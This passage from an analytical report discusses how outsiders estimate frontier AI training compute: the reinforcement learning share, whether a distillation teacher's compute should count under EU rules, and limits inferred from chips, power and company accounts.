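| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, later settings | Published rollout numbers and length limit | 6e21 to 1e23 FLOP | 0.2% to 3% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours, with assumed utilisation | About 1e23 FLOP | Under 1% |
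| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Published rollout numbers, with length read off a chart | Under 1e20 FLOP | Under 0.01% |

Benchmark scores don't reliably show how much reinforcement learning a model had. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 78.0%, ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 71.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 70.4%, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*. Yet Phi-4-reasoning-plus had used at least a hundred times less reinforcement learning than R1.

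Most of the model's skill came from fine-tuning that Microsoft did before the reinforcement learning, using worked solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. This fine-tuning covered 16 billion tokens and took about 1.3e21 FLOP by the counting formula, more than 30 times the compute used in the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model, which Microsoft released as Phi-4-reasoning, scored 63.1% on AIME, and the 90 steps of reinforcement learning added 15 points.

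Those 90 steps covered only mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the Microsoft model's score went from 53.8% to 53.1%, while R1 scored 65.9%. A broader set of tests would have made the Microsoft model look less like R1, but readers still couldn't have told how much compute either had used. More compute also doesn't reliably raise scores. Microsoft found no further gain from training past step 90. R1-Zero's performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout, so part of its improvement came from the longer answers this allowed.

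Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning works much better on a model that is already capable, because such a model gets enough answers right for the scores to be informative. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell how capable it was before reinforcement learning.

### What closed developers have said

OpenAI gave its clearest clue in April 2025, when it launched o3, a successor to o1. A chart in the launch video plotted AIME scores against training compute and placed o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't say whether the compute axis covered all of the training or only the reinforcement learning.

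Epoch AI concluded that the chart almost certainly showed reinforcement learning compute, not total training compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about 10,000 times less compute than o3 but still scored around 25% on AIME. A model with so little total compute would probably have done very badly on that test. If the chart showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 and stop most of them partway through pretraining, which makes little sense. OpenAI's written announcement (2025) fits Epoch AI's conclusion, since it mentions "an additional order of magnitude" of training compute while discussing reinforcement learning, but it gives no absolute figure.

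Without knowing how much compute o1's reinforcement learning used, outsiders can't tell how much the tenfold increase added to o3's total. Suppose that both models had the same amount of pretraining. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, o3's used 10%, and the total rose by only 9%. If o1's used 20%, as the first estimate for R1, a model with similar scores, had suggested, o3's used 200%, and the total was two and a half times as large. OpenAI's count also may or may not include graders and discarded rollouts.

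Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI that spending on reinforcement learning "is small for all players", and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were already working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 3e24 FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that rate, $1 million pays for about 5e23 FLOP and $200 million for 1e26. Lower utilisation in reinforcement learning would reduce both amounts of compute. Amodei knew Anthropic's own spending but must have been guessing about its competitors', and the $1 million may not be what any particular model cost.

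The remark was also out of date within months. Epoch AI expected that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it apparently had between o1 and o3, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, around fourfold a year. At tenfold every four months, a share of 1% reaches 100% in eight months. An estimator who knows the growth rate but misdates a model's training by four months will get its reinforcement learning compute wrong by a factor of ten.

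xAI's *Grok 4* (July 2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If "scale" means operations, reinforcement learning made up about half of Grok 4's training compute. If it means chip-hours, the share could be considerably smaller, because chip utilisation is usually lower in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. With equal chip-hours, reinforcement learning would therefore have used between one-seventh and four-thirds as many operations as pretraining.

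The announcement also mentions "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", but does not specify the baseline. R&D World reported that at the launch, Elon Musk said Grok 4 had 100 times the training of Grok 2, with a tenfold increase at each of the two generations, and Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, said the model's reinforcement learning compute was ten times that of any rival model. Ba could hardly have checked this, since the rivals had not published their figures.

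Musk's figure is hard to reconcile with the written announcement. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, it would at most double the total, so a tenfold increase over Grok 3 would also need about five times as much pretraining. He may have meant that reinforcement learning alone grew tenfold. The announcement also says new methods made training six times more compute-efficient. If xAI counted that gain as extra compute, a tenfold increase would be less than a doubling in actual operations. Outsiders can safely conclude only that reinforcement learning's share of training compute was no longer negligible.

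OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives no figure for training compute, is no more help.

### The estimate for GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, outsiders had good reason to think that its reinforcement learning used a lot of compute, but they had no way to measure how much. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining. Its median estimate for GPT-5's total training compute is 5e25 FLOP, and it thinks the true figure is probably below 1e26.

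A twentyfold range for reinforcement learning compute produces a smaller range for total training compute. If pretraining took 3.5e25 FLOP, a figure chosen here to give a total near Epoch AI's median, the total is between 3.9e25 and 1.05e26 FLOP, a factor of 2.7. Pretraining compute is also uncertain, since OpenAI has published neither GPT-5's size nor its token count. As reinforcement learning's share of compute rises, uncertainty about it has a larger effect on the total. If it were known only to lie between 100% and 2,000% of pretraining compute, also a twentyfold range, the total would vary by a factor of more than ten.

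The same estimate implies that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Every previous GPT model had probably taken more than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) starts its explanation with new reinforcement learning methods, which made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, if a model had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, spending the $2 million on the new methods instead would cut the pretraining needed to $20 million. The factor of ten rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

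OpenAI could have built a still better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it ran short of time. Reinforcement learning at a new scale takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs high-quality tasks that people must design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and those had to serve customers and run experiments as well as train new models.

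The argument is plausible, but it is based on what OpenAI had reason to do, not on any measurement of GPT-5. It assumes that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 and couldn't make up the difference in compute with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took several times as much compute as pretraining, GPT-5 could have matched GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI considers that unlikely for a model of mid-2025. It expected the exception to be brief, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to run reinforcement learning on larger models.

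## Should a teacher model's compute count, and can outsiders detect it?

Besides reinforcement learning, distillation is another way to get more ability out of a smaller model. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Training the student takes the same compute whoever wrote the tokens, but some of the student's ability comes from compute that went into the teacher. That compute can be many times what the student's own training run used, and outsiders may know nothing about it.

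### What the student learns from

For each position in a text, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns only from the token that really came next. After "The capital of Australia is", the text supplies "Canberra". A teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and tiny amounts to thousands of other tokens, so a student that trains on these probabilities also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. Researchers call the real next token the hard target and the teacher's probabilities the soft targets. A developer can combine the two in the quantity that training tries to reduce:

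loss = w × (−log q(next token)) + (1 − w) × (−Σ p(i) × log q(i))

Here q is the student's probability for a token, p is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term falls as the student gives more probability to the real token, and the second falls as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The weight w sets how much each term counts.

This form of distillation requires the teacher's full output, so developers mostly use it with their own models or with open-weight ones. The French company Mistral describes an example in *Ministral 3* (2026). When Mistral fine-tuned its 3-billion-parameter reasoning model on written examples alone, the model became wordy and repetitive and sometimes never stopped writing. Training on the output probabilities of another Mistral model, Magistral Small 1.2, made it less wordy and stabilised the reinforcement learning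 that followed.

A second form of distillation trains the student only on the teacher's written answers. It gives the student less information per token, but anyone who can send the teacher questions can do it. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning this way, on more than 1.4 million prompts with answers from OpenAI's o3-mini.

The teacher can also write or select the training data. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Microsoft had models rewrite problems, such as turning a geometry proof into a question with a numerical answer that a program could check. It also used a strong model to choose questions, which can shape the student without adding any of the strong model's text to the training data. When a question had no verified answer, Microsoft treated the strong model's most common answer as correct and kept the question if a weaker model often disagreed with that answer.

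### Why a developer might never release the teacher

Distillation reduces the compute needed to run a model. In Meta's Llama 4 family, announced in April 2025, the teacher, Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters, while the students, Scout and Maverick, have 17 billion each. A student therefore needs about a seventeenth of the teacher's arithmetic for each token it generates. When a model serves millions of people, the compute saved can soon exceed the compute used to train the teacher.

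Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credits distillation from Behemoth for the quality of the student models, and describes the process most fully for Maverick. Meta used both hard and soft targets and changed their relative weight during training. It released Scout and Maverick while Behemoth was still in training. In July 2025, Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* relayed a New York Times report that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance, and that senior staff had discussed abandoning it. A January 2026 overview, *The Llama 4 Herd*, still lists Behemoth as a preview.

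Behemoth's training compute is unusually easy to estimate for an unreleased model. Meta said the data mixture for the model family contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth and Maverick each trained on 30 trillion tokens, Behemoth would have taken about 5.2e25 FLOP and Maverick about 3.1e24. Behemoth, the teacher, would then be well above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, and Maverick, the student, well below it.

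Behemoth may have been too disappointing to sell, but other teacher models might stay private because they cost too much to run or because a rival could distil them once they were on sale.

### Documented teachers and suspected ones

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models are the best-documented case of one company training models on the output of another company's model. For mathematics, Nvidia had DeepSeek-R1 generate 16 solutions to each problem and removed those that didn't reach the expected answer. It also used R1 to generate training data for programming, science and general conversation. The fine-tuning data described in *Llama-Nemotron* includes about 3.9 million answers with written-out reasoning.

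Generating the answers took little compute. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so it needs about 74 billion operations per token. Assuming the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, R1 generated 39 billion tokens and used 2.9e21 FLOP. Even if Nvidia had discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the total would be under 0.1% of the compute Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia started from. Counting R1's own pretraining, at about 3.3e24 FLOP, would add 8%.

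Data generation can use much more compute. Epoch AI estimates it at about a quarter of the pretraining compute for Phi-4, the model that Microsoft later turned into Phi-4-reasoning, because OpenAI's larger GPT-4o generated so much of the text. Epoch AI considers Phi-4 a fairly extreme case.

Outsiders mostly have to guess whether a closed model had a teacher. In a December 2026 LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov tried to explain Anthropic's published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Nesov suggested that Claude Opus 4.8 might be the result of further pretraining with distillation from Mythos 5, a model that Nesov believes took more compute. Nesov also considered that Anthropic might simply have trained Opus 4.8 for much longer than Opus 4.6. An outsider can't tell from the loss alone which explanation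 is right, and Nesov cited no statement from Anthropic that Opus had a teacher. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have distilled a larger model to make GPT-5 cheaper to run, but this isn't evidence that it did.

### One student, four totals

As an invented example, suppose a student model has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3e25 FLOP. Its teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and also trained on 50 trillion tokens, which took 3e26 FLOP. The teacher then generated 2 trillion tokens of training data for the student, using 2 trillion operations per token. The teacher has five students in total.

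| What the count includes | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | 3e25 | 3.0e25 FLOP |
| Student and data generation | 3e25 + 4e24 | 3.4e25 FLOP |
| Student, data generation and the whole teacher | 3e25 + 4e24 + 3e26 | 3.3e26 FLOP |
| Student, data generation and a fifth of the teacher | 3e25 + 4e24 + 6e25 | 9.4e25 FLOP |

The highest total is 11 times the lowest, even though every input is known. Data generation adds little in this example because the teacher wrote only a small part of the student's data. If the student had learned from the teacher's full probabilities on all 50 trillion tokens, the teacher would have had to process all of them, using 1e26 FLOP. The second total would then be 1.3e26 FLOP.

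Meta avoided most of that compute by distilling Maverick while it was pretraining Behemoth. A model has to calculate its output probabilities during training anyway, so Maverick could learn from the ones Behemoth was already producing. Meta ran Behemoth separately on data that only Maverick used. Running it separately on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.7e25 FLOP, more than five times the compute of Maverick's own training. Whether to count any of the shared work in Maverick's total is an accounting choice that could put the model on either side of the EU's threshold.

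If the teacher's compute is divided among its students, each student's total changes whenever the developer trains another. Training a sixth student a year later would lower the first student's total from 9.4e25 to 8.4e25 FLOP, although nothing about that model has changed. Outsiders would also need to know how many students there were, including any the developer never released.

### The rules in use

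Epoch AI's totals come closest to the first row because they leave out synthetic data generation, but its database does include the compute of a pretrained base model used as a component. By that rule, the total for Llama-Nemotron Ultra includes the roughly 4e25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B, because Nvidia reused that model's parameters. It includes no compute from R1, because Nvidia used that model's answers instead.

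The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come closest to the second row. They count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples. They exclude public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That makes sense for text found on the web, but the exclusion as worded applies no matter who published the data, so a developer that generated a large dataset and then released it could apparently leave out the compute used to generate it.

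The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The exemption for training a "parent" (teacher) model used in distillation fits oddly with that rule. The guidelines don't mention the teacher's output probabilities, but the compute used to produce them seems to count under the general rule, since only the teacher's training is exempt.

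Like Epoch AI, the Commission treats copied parameters differently from copied behaviour. If a developer starts the student from another model's parameters, or merges several models, all the compute used to produce those parameters counts. In the invented example, a student made by cutting down the teacher would start with a compute count of 3e26 FLOP, while one that learned from the teacher's text would start with 4e24, even though the two might be equally capable.

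The exemption may be narrower than it looks. The Commission defines a "model" broadly to include anything a provider develops downstream of a large pretraining run, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw. If a provider distils its own regulated model, the student might therefore fall under the same obligations. It is less clear whether this applies to a student like Maverick, which had its own large pretraining run.

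### Should the teacher count?

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that regulators should count all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including compute used for teacher models. Otherwise a developer can put most of the compute into a teacher, use much less to train a student on its outputs, and report only the student's compute. They call this the distillation loophole. They also credited the Commission's earlier draft with counting teachers' compute, but the final guidelines don't count it.

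Early experiments with distillation suggest that the loophole could be large. The language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, according to Epoch AI. A regulator who counted only the student's training run would have underestimated the total compute by a factor of more than 30. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, though, and the ratio may be quite different for a frontier model.

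Counting R1 as a teacher would add little to DeepSeek-V3's training compute, which weakens Casper and colleagues' main example. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million for V3 leaves out R1, from which V3 learned during post-training. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own pretrained base, so V3's total already includes most of R1's compute, and adding all of R1 would count that pretraining twice. The rest was R1's reinforcement learning, which took 3% of V3's pretraining compute or less, judging by the published settings for its forerunner, R1-Zero.

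Including the teacher's full compute in each student's total generally risks double counting. If all five students in the invented example used the same amount of compute and the developer reported 3.3e26 FLOP for each, the totals would add up to about 1.7e27, although the developer had used only 4.7e26. The teacher may also have had a teacher, and there is no obvious place to stop counting.

The rule would also cover models that are far from the frontier. A 3-billion-parameter student of a 3e26 FLOP teacher would count as one of the most compute-intensive models in the world, although a model of that size can't learn most of what the teacher can do. Developers also wouldn't always know the teacher's compute, since a company that buys answers from a rival's closed model has no record of how much compute was used to train it.

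Even the milder duty to count data generation met opposition. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls it technically infeasible to isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic portions of a dataset, since only some of the generated data reaches the final training mixture. The Commission's rule on discarded samples largely answers this objection, because a provider that counts everything it generated for the model doesn't need to trace which samples were kept, and logging the number of tokens a model writes is not difficult. The objection is stronger for data that a company generated years earlier for several projects.

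Casper and colleagues would exempt openly available models and data, since anyone can use those for free. They suggest still counting resources that the developer itself released recently, for example within six months before development began, which would keep developers from publishing datasets just to exempt them. For answers bought from a closed model, they would accept an estimate based on context and the market price of compute.

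Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a correction that a regulator could apply without the teacher's records, knowing only that there was a teacher. They recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer has reused a model through distillation or similar techniques. The student in the example would then count as anything up to 3e26 FLOP. The correction is crude, and they acknowledge that current estimates of such savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

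Whether to count a teacher model's compute depends on what the estimate is for. The student's own compute is the right measure of the final training run, and adding the teacher's would make the figure less comparable between models. But the student's compute alone is too low as a guide to what the model can do, by an amount nobody can calculate reliably. Listing the two separately would avoid most of this problem, and an outside estimate that gives only the student's compute should at least mention a known teacher.

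### What an outsider could detect

Similar phrasing and layout in two models' answers are weak evidence of distillation. The web now contains a great deal of chatbot text, so a developer who trains on web data trains on some of it without choosing a teacher. Even a model that gives a rival's name as its own may do so only because its training data included conversations that people posted online.

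Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, particularly if two models give the same unusual wrong answer to many obscure questions. Models often agree on correct answers simply because they are correct, but a question can have many wrong answers, so two models are less likely to pick the same one by chance. Still, two models can share errors because they were trained on the same flawed source, or because both developers started from the same open-weight model.

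Both tests require access to the teacher, so an outsider can use them only if the teacher is on sale or free to download. They fail when the company never released the teacher, which is the case that matters most for frontier models.

Unusually strong performance for a small model's size is a clue that it had a teacher, and outsiders can look for it without access to the teacher. Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on most of Microsoft's tests. The larger model also had a teacher, R1, so having a teacher can't by itself explain the gap. Microsoft attributes much of its model's success to careful selection of the training questions. Scores are also noisy. Microsoft found that two five-run averages for the same model could differ by 5 to 10 percentage points on AIME, a mathematics competition.

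Even if an outsider were certain from a model's style and errors that another model had taught it, they would not know how many tokens the student had received from the teacher or how many the developer had discarded. They also would not know the teacher's training compute unless its developer had published it, because the student's errors do not show whether the teacher took 3e25 or 3e26 FLOP to train.

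Phi-4-reasoning shows that detecting a teacher model would add little to a compute estimate. Microsoft named the teacher, o3-mini, and gave the number of prompts, but OpenAI hasn't published o3-mini's size or training compute, so outsiders can calculate only the first of the four totals. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, they can approximate the others because DeepSeek published the parameter and token counts of R1's base model. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model doesn't rule out a teacher, since a student trained from scratch on a larger model's outputs would also fit that description.

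## Why does a company's total compute not reveal what one model took?

A developer can keep a model's size, training data and teacher model secret, but it still has to buy or rent chips and house them. Chip makers report their sales, satellites photograph the data centres, and publicly traded companies must publish accounts. Outsiders can use these records to estimate a company's total compute fairly well, but they know much less about how the company divides it among serving customers, running experiments and training several models.

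### What chips, buildings and accounts reveal

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* presents a database of AI chip sales based on financial reports and company disclosures. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, using each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Josh You (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at around 20 million H100 equivalents. He estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the total in operation, for research, training and serving customers combined.

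OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this power into a number of chips. Because OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling, then divides the power by what each type of chip and its server need. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. Few outside estimates of the compute used to train a single frontier model are as precise.

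Anthropic's capacity is less certain, partly because it rents three kinds of chip: Nvidia's, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch AI also estimated that a campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. It estimates that Anthropic's total capacity is equivalent to over a million H100s. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI isn't sure what to include, because some of the laboratory's compute may support Google's ordinary business.

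The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. An amended filing reported compute and infrastructure costs of $9.9 billion for the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You (2026) in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The filing also lists about $895 billion of future commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The quarterly accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

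Future commitments have no bearing on models that already exist, but past spending sets an upper limit on their training compute. Epoch AI has used prices of $1.50 to $3 for an hour on an H100. At $2, with the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 35% utilisation, Anthropic's quarter works out as follows:

$9.9 billion ÷ $2 ≈ 5 billion chip-hours

5 billion × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 6e27 FLOP

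On these assumptions, no Anthropic model could have used more than 6e27 FLOP in the quarter. The true limit is probably lower, because Anthropic bought about half of this compute on short-term contracts, which cost considerably more. But 6e27 FLOP is around a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, so the limit rules out very little.

Subtracting the compute that serves customers doesn't much lower the limit on what one model could have taken. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. Removing a third of the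 third-quarter bill would reduce the limit from 6e27 to 4e27 FLOP. How the company divides its R&D compute is a larger uncertainty.

### How much R&D compute goes into final training runs

Epoch AI studied this question for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had shown investors, put training compute at $3 billion, compute for serving customers at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion. The documents dated from September, so they included projections for the last quarter. The research figure was only part of the cost, because OpenAI was spreading the cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. It then combined research and training compute, because it didn't know how OpenAI separated them, and arrived at about $5 billion of R&D compute.

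Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025. These included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the first reasoning models and the video generator Sora Turbo. Together these runs cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

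Most of the $500 million was for GPT-4.5, which cost about $390 million if we use the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, duration and price. At the top of all three ranges, it would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute. Epoch AI could therefore have greatly underestimated GPT-4.5's cost and still be right that most R&D compute went elsewhere.

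Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, made it possible to check whether OpenAI was unusual. Both disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, so Epoch AI could convert operation counts into costs. It divided the operations by the chips' actual speed to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a price per hour. For example, a pretraining run of 1e24 FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million hours on Nvidia's H800, which at $2 an hour costs $2.2 million. Developers spend this money before a model comes out, so Epoch AI matched each year of spending with models released a quarter later.

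| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final training runs were a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. The exact shares are less reliable. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Epoch AI estimated at between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments for Hailuo.

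Epoch AI's other breakdown puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million in the table for twelve months. The two figures may cover different expenses, but if the twelve-month total is too low, the share for final runs should be lower than 22.6%.

Epoch AI had reason to expect that a developer behind the frontier would spend a larger share of its budget on final runs, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work and so should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

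These are also shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail or engineers stop to find a fault. If the final runs reached 35% utilisation and everything else 15%, final runs that received a tenth of the spending would account for about a fifth of the operations.

An outsider might still apply the shares to a company whose R&D spending is public. Applied to Anthropic's $4.1 billion in 2025, they give $390 million to $930 million for final runs, or 2.5e26 to 5.8e26 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation. That total covers all the models from a year's spending. If the largest model took 30% to 80% of it, its training compute was between 7e25 and 4.6e26 FLOP, a sixfold range. The real uncertainty is larger, because both the shares and the division among models are guesses, and Anthropic's own practice may be quite different.

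### Anthropic's own allocation figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives some information about the company's practice and proposes three measures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

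Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, and that AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Because these figures come from the developer, they avoid the guesswork in Epoch AI's studies and give outsiders some indication of the company's priorities.

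Anthropic's compute measures can't be turned into the training compute of a model such as Claude Fable 5, because they divide compute by type of work, not by model. They also cover only a week, while a large training run can last for months. To estimate a model's total, an outsider would need to know the company's total compute for each week of the run and the share that went to that model. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor the measures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes audited records for the whole industry, but its example categories are just as broad: AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers.

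### The estimate for GPT-4.5

Outsiders could link GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, to specific hardware. Epoch AI had more evidence about the machines than about the model, so it used the hardware method. It traced the training to a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and concluded from satellite images and another analyst's estimate that the cluster had between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It thought the run had probably started in May 2024 and ended in September, so it estimated a duration of 90 to 165 days.

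Epoch AI needed only the cost for its spending study, so it multiplied chip-hours by price. The same inputs also give training compute, if utilisation was 35%:

40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 1.1e26 FLOP

100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 4.9e26 FLOP

The middle of this range is about 2.3e26 FLOP, or 11 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The full range overstates the uncertainty about chips and duration. Epoch AI gave each input a 10% chance of being below its low estimate and a 10% chance of being above its high one. If the errors are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that both inputs were below their low estimates, and a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value is roughly 1.3e26 to 4e26 FLOP.

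Uncertainty about utilisation widens the range further. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the estimate runs from 9e25 to 7e26 FLOP. This is still a fairly good estimate for a model whose developer published neither its size nor its token count. Every value in the range is far above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

Analysts could make the estimate because OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-4.5 at one large site that they could identify and measure, using one type of chip whose speed is public. The run was also long enough that an error of a few weeks in its estimated length would matter little, and large enough that it plausibly occupied most of the site. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so the usual utilisation rates for pretraining should apply to nearly all of its training.

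Any of these assumptions could still be wrong. If OpenAI used only half of the cluster for GPT-4.5, the estimate is twice the true value. The estimate is too low if OpenAI used the whole cluster plus chips at other sites, or if it did much of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format.

### Why the same method is harder to apply now

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. This growth makes it harder to estimate how many chips a training run used, because a developer can add chips during the run. If a site grew at that rate during a five-month run and the developer used every chip as it arrived, an estimate based on the number of chips at the start would be about 23% too low, and one based on the number at the end would be about 27% too high. Both errors are small compared with the error from not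 knowing which sites took part.

Developers may have more reason to use several sites in future. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. This can't continue for long, because chips and training methods improve so fast that developers would do better to start a run later than to train for more than about nine months. Epoch AI expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. To keep increasing compute at the same pace, developers would have to add chips faster, either by building larger clusters more quickly or by distributing a run across more clusters.

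When developers pretrain a model across several sites, each site typically holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the data. The sites then exchange parameter updates to keep the copies the same. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, each full exchange could be about 2 terabytes, so developers need very fast connections or a method that exchanges less often. Satellites can photograph the buildings but not the data passing between them. If a company has three sites with 100,000 chips each and an outsider doesn't know how many took part, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three.

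The type of chip matters as well. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about two-thirds of the H100's peak. For a company such as Anthropic, an outsider would have to know which chips trained the model as well as how many were used.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among distant sites than pretraining is. A chip that generates rollouts needs an up-to-date copy of the model and a set of tasks, and the text it sends back is tiny compared with the model. It doesn't have to exchange parameter changes with thousands of other chips. A developer can therefore generate rollouts on whatever chips are free, including older ones and those that serve customers during the day but are mostly idle at night.

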